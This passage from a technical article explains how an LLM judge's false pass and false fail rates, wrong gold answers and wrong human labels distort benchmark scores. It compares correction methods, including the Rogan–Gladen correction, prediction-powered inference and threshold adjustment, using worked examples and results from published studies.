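Response-level scoring makes the problem worse, because one wrongly rejected claim fails the whole answer. If an answer has n correct claims and the grader independently rejects each with probability r, the answer passes with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. With 20 claims and a 3% false fail rate, the probability of passing is 0.97²⁰, or 54%. The table shows how often a fully correct answer passes.

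| Correct claims in the answer | 1% false fail rate | 3% false fail rate | 5% false fail rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 86% | 77% |
| 20 | 82% | 54% | 36% |
| 40 | 67% | 30% | 13% |

Two chatbots that never make mistakes could therefore get very different scores because one writes longer answers. For 90% of correct 20-claim answers to pass, the grader can wrongly reject at most about one claim in 190.

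Real grader errors are probably not independent. A grader that misreads a document may reject several claims in the same answer, so the errors affect fewer answers. The pass rate for answers with 20 correct claims would then be between 54% and 97%.

### Adding wrong gold answers

A judge that compares replies with gold answers measures how often they match, so the formula needs the share of matching answers, m, in place of t:

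s = m(1 − r) + (1 − m)a, where m = t − x + y

Here x is the share of questions where the model answers truthfully but the gold answer is wrong, and y is the share where the model repeats a wrong gold answer.

Suppose 10% of a benchmark's gold answers are wrong, and the judge has a false fail rate of 2% and a false pass rate of 1%. A model that is always right matches 90% of the gold answers, so it would score 90% with a perfect judge. With this judge it scores 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.01, or 88.3%.

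Wrong gold answers can let a less accurate model outscore a more accurate one. Suppose 10 of 100 questions have wrong gold answers, and the judge compares responses with the gold answers without error. A model that answers every question correctly would score 90%. A second model answers 87 of the other 90 questions correctly, and on the ten it repeats the wrong gold answer six times and gives the true answer four times. Its true accuracy is 91%, but it would score 93%.

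### Working backwards from the score

Solving the first formula for t gives an estimate of the true rate:

t = (s − a) / (1 − a − r)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For the system that scored 77.8% with GPT-4o, the corrected score is (0.778 − 0.323) / 0.506, or 90%.

The answer is exact only because the example assumes that GPT-4o's error rates are exact. The published false pass rate is based on about 62 ungrounded answers, so the true rate could plausibly be from 21% to 44%, which would put the corrected score between 87% and 92%. The effect is small because a system with a true score of 90% has few bad answers for the judge to accept. For a system with a true score of 50%, the same uncertainty would mean the corrected score could be anywhere from 35% to 59%.

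The false fail rate has a smaller margin of error, about 4 points, because it was estimated from roughly 344 grounded answers. But the rate applies to nine-tenths of this system's answers, so an error of that size would shift the corrected score by about 7 points either way.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, propose publishing the corrected score with a confidence interval that includes all of these uncertainties. If the judge grades n answers and its error rates come from m₀ bad and m₁ good answers that people have labelled, the variance of the corrected score is approximately

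[ s(1 − s)/n + (1 − t)² a(1 − a)/m₀ + t² r(1 − r)/m₁ ] / (1 − a − r)²

The 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, with small adjustments for limited samples. For the 90% system, using all 1,719 FACTS prompts, it runs from about 82% to 99%. If people had instead used the same number of labels, about 400, to grade the system's own answers, the margin would have been about 3 points without a judge. But with the correction, one set of labels can serve many systems, provided the judge's error rates stay the same.

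The grader's error rates may not carry over from one set of answers to another. At the error rates that Cheng and colleagues found for GPT-4o on another set of answers, possibly with a different template, a score of 77.8% corrects to about 40% instead of 90%.

The method worked as intended in simulations where the rates stayed the same. Lee, Zeng and colleagues simulated a judge with a 30% false pass rate and a 10% false fail rate, using 200 labels and 1,000 test answers. The method's intervals contained the true score about 95% of the time, while intervals around the raw score almost never did, except at a few values.

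They also applied it to human votes on which of two chatbots gave the better reply, and checked how often it ranked six chatbots in exactly the right order. With Gemini 3 Flash as judge and a tenth of the votes as labels, the corrected scores gave the right order in 37% of 100 random splits, while the raw scores never did. With GPT-4.1 as judge, the raw scores were already right in 86% of splits, and correction reduced this to 46%. They had estimated the judge's error rates separately for each chatbot, and the noise in those estimates did more harm than the judge's bias. With four times as many labels, correction helped again: the corrected scores were right in 75% of splits, compared with 61% for the raw scores.

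### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, starts from the human labels and uses the judge to refine them. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* by Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compares it with the Rogan–Gladen correction. People and the judge both grade a random sample of a system's answers, and the judge alone grades the rest. The estimate is

h + λ(s_rest − s_sample)

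where h is the share of the sample that people passed, and s_sample and s_rest are the shares that the judge passed in the sample and in the rest. In the basic version, λ is 1. Suppose people pass 85% of 200 answers and the judge passes 75% of them. If the judge then passes 77% of 5,000 more, the sample was probably slightly harder than average, and the estimate rises from 85% to 87%.

A refinement called PPI++ chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the judge's verdicts correlate only weakly with human verdicts, λ is close to zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. The method doesn't divide by 1 − a − r, so a poor judge can't push the estimate to extreme values.

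Chen and colleagues tested the methods on human votes between pairs of chatbots, using 10% of the votes as labels. The 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide for PPI++, 35 to 44 for basic PPI, and 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen, which gives almost no information about a number between 0 and 100. But each test had only 41 to 49 labels, and by the standard formula those labels alone would give an interval about 25 points wide. PPI++ seems to have done better than Rogan–Gladen mainly by relying less on the judge.

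The two methods also fail under different conditions. PPI needs labelled answers from the system under test, or one very like it, while Rogan–Gladen can use labelled answers from another system if the judge's error rates are the same for both. Suppose the labelled answers come from a system that is right 75% of the time, and the system under test is right 50% of the time. With the judge from the simulations, basic PPI would give 60%, while Rogan–Gladen would give the correct 50%.

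Fiedler gives an example where the error rates don't carry over. The table shows each method's estimate of Gemma's lead over Qwen when Mistral Large is the judge, in points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Mathematics (true lead 0.3) | Biology (true lead 4.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, with Qwen's error rates for both models | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
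| Rogan–Gladen, with each model's own error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) |
| PPI++ | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) |

Using Qwen's error rates for both models made the result worse, because the correction divided the gap between their scores by 0.38, enlarging a gap that already had the wrong sign. Measuring each model's error rates separately took twice as many labels and produced an interval too wide to use. PPI++ did best and needed no more labels than the shared-rate correction. In biology it got the direction right but tripled the size of the lead, probably because it relied on a labelled sample in which Gemma happened to do unusually well.

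Fiedler recommends checking 1 − a − r for each model before applying any correction. In biology it was 0.38 for Qwen but only 0.09 for Gemma, which is barely better than random verdicts. A difference that large is a clear warning against using the same error rates for both models, but a smaller difference doesn't make shared rates safe. In mathematics the difference between the models was within the margin of error, and the shared correction still gave a wrong answer with high confidence.

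### Moving the threshold

A developer can also adjust a support checker's passing threshold. Godbole and Jia tried this with Bespoke-7B on the four parts of RAGTruth. They set the threshold using one model's labelled claims, then measured how far the checker's estimates for the other five models were from the error rates found by human annotators. They repeated this with each model in turn. The table shows the average difference in percentage points.

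| Type of text | No adjustment | Rogan–Gladen | Threshold set to match the human error rate | Threshold set for best balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| Answers to search questions | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 20.2 |
| Recent news summaries | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Descriptions of businesses from Yelp data | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 | 19.3 |

Matching the human error rate helped on all four, while Rogan–Gladen (which the paper calls "adjusted counts") made three of them worse. Rogan–Gladen did worst when the labels came from the most accurate model, which had made too few unsupported claims to measure the false pass rate. With those labels, the average difference on the CNN/Daily Mail summaries was 65.6 points.

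Choosing the threshold with the best balanced accuracy made the estimates worse on all four. That threshold best separates good claims from bad ones, but the estimated error rate is accurate only when the grader passes as many bad claims as it fails good ones.

Choosing a threshold at which the checker's two kinds of error cancel out suits only models with similar error rates. Suppose a model makes unsupported claims 10% of the time, and the chosen threshold gives a false fail rate of 5% and a false pass rate of 45%. Out of 1,000 claims, the checker wrongly rejects 45 supported claims and wrongly accepts 45 unsupported ones, so its estimate is the correct 10%. If the next model makes unsupported claims 30% of the time, the same threshold gives an estimate of only 20%. The method also doesn't work for a judge that gives only a verdict, because there is no score to apply a threshold to.

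### Whether the judge saves any human labels

All of these methods need human labels, which could instead be used to grade the system directly. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) calculated which use is more efficient for 56 pairs of a judge and a model under test. Even with unlimited judge verdicts, the Rogan–Gladen correction needed fewer labels than direct grading for only 6 pairs on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, and for none on a similar test with pictures.

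The best pair, GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, reduced the number of human labels needed by about a third. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the right verdict on 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but correcting Sonnet's scores would take four times as many human labels as grading the answers directly. About 80% of GPT-5.5's answers were right, so a judge can be about 80% accurate by accepting nearly all of them. When Choi and colleagues included the cost of running the judge, each of the six favorable pairs saved money only if a human label cost more than a break-even price, which ranged from 9 cents to $21.55 across the pairs.

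Other studies found similarly small savings. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), which compared judges' ratings with workers' own, found that adding the judges' predictions to a small human sample did not consistently improve precision. The improvement is limited because verdicts that account for a share R² of the variation in people's verdicts can reduce the standard error by at most 1 − √(1 − R²). In that study R² was at most 0.085, so the largest possible reduction was 4.3%. For GPT-4o in the FACTS example, R² would be about 0.13, so thousands of its verdicts would improve precision about as much as 15% more human labels.

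*The RAT* (2026), a study of systems that answer from retrieved documents, added up to 5,000 judge-labelled examples to 200 human-labelled ones. It concluded that many labels from a judge with a high false pass rate can't replace even a modest number of human labels.

The judges in the study by Choi and colleagues had no gold answers. At the error rates Claude Opus 5.5 had on Han and colleagues' solar-cell questions when it could see the computed answers, direct grading would need nearly 30 times as many labels as the correction. But the correction would change the score by less than half a point, so it saves the most labels when the uncorrected score is already close to accurate.

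Choosing the sample more carefully can save some labelling effort, even without a judge. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by the model's confidence and sampled from each group in proportion to its size. With 200 labels, the typical error was 2.5 points, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample. Sampling the same number from every group gave a larger error, 4.6 points, because it used labels on small groups that hardly affect the total.

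### When the labels are wrong

Every method here assumes that the human labels are correct. Lee, Zeng and colleagues explicitly assume that people agree on the right verdict or settle their disagreements beforehand. The labels also have to come from the same kind of data as the answers under test, with the same task, similar documents and, for PPI, the same system.

Bad labels can make the corrected score less accurate than the original. Peisakhovsky and colleagues found errors in 128 of 500 summaries that people had labelled as free of errors. Measured against those labels, a perfect grader would have a false fail rate of 25.6%. If it gave a new model an accurate score of 60%, the Rogan–Gladen correction would raise that to 60 / 0.744, or 81%, by counting as correct some outputs with errors like those the labellers missed.

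No correction can detect a mistake that the labels and the grader share. In the example with 10% wrong gold answers, the fully accurate model scored 88.3%. If the labellers also rely on the gold answers, the correction gives (0.883 − 0.01) / 0.97, or 90%. This removes the effect of the judge's mistakes but doesn't recover the ten points lost to wrong gold answers. More labels of the same kind would only narrow the confidence interval around 90%.
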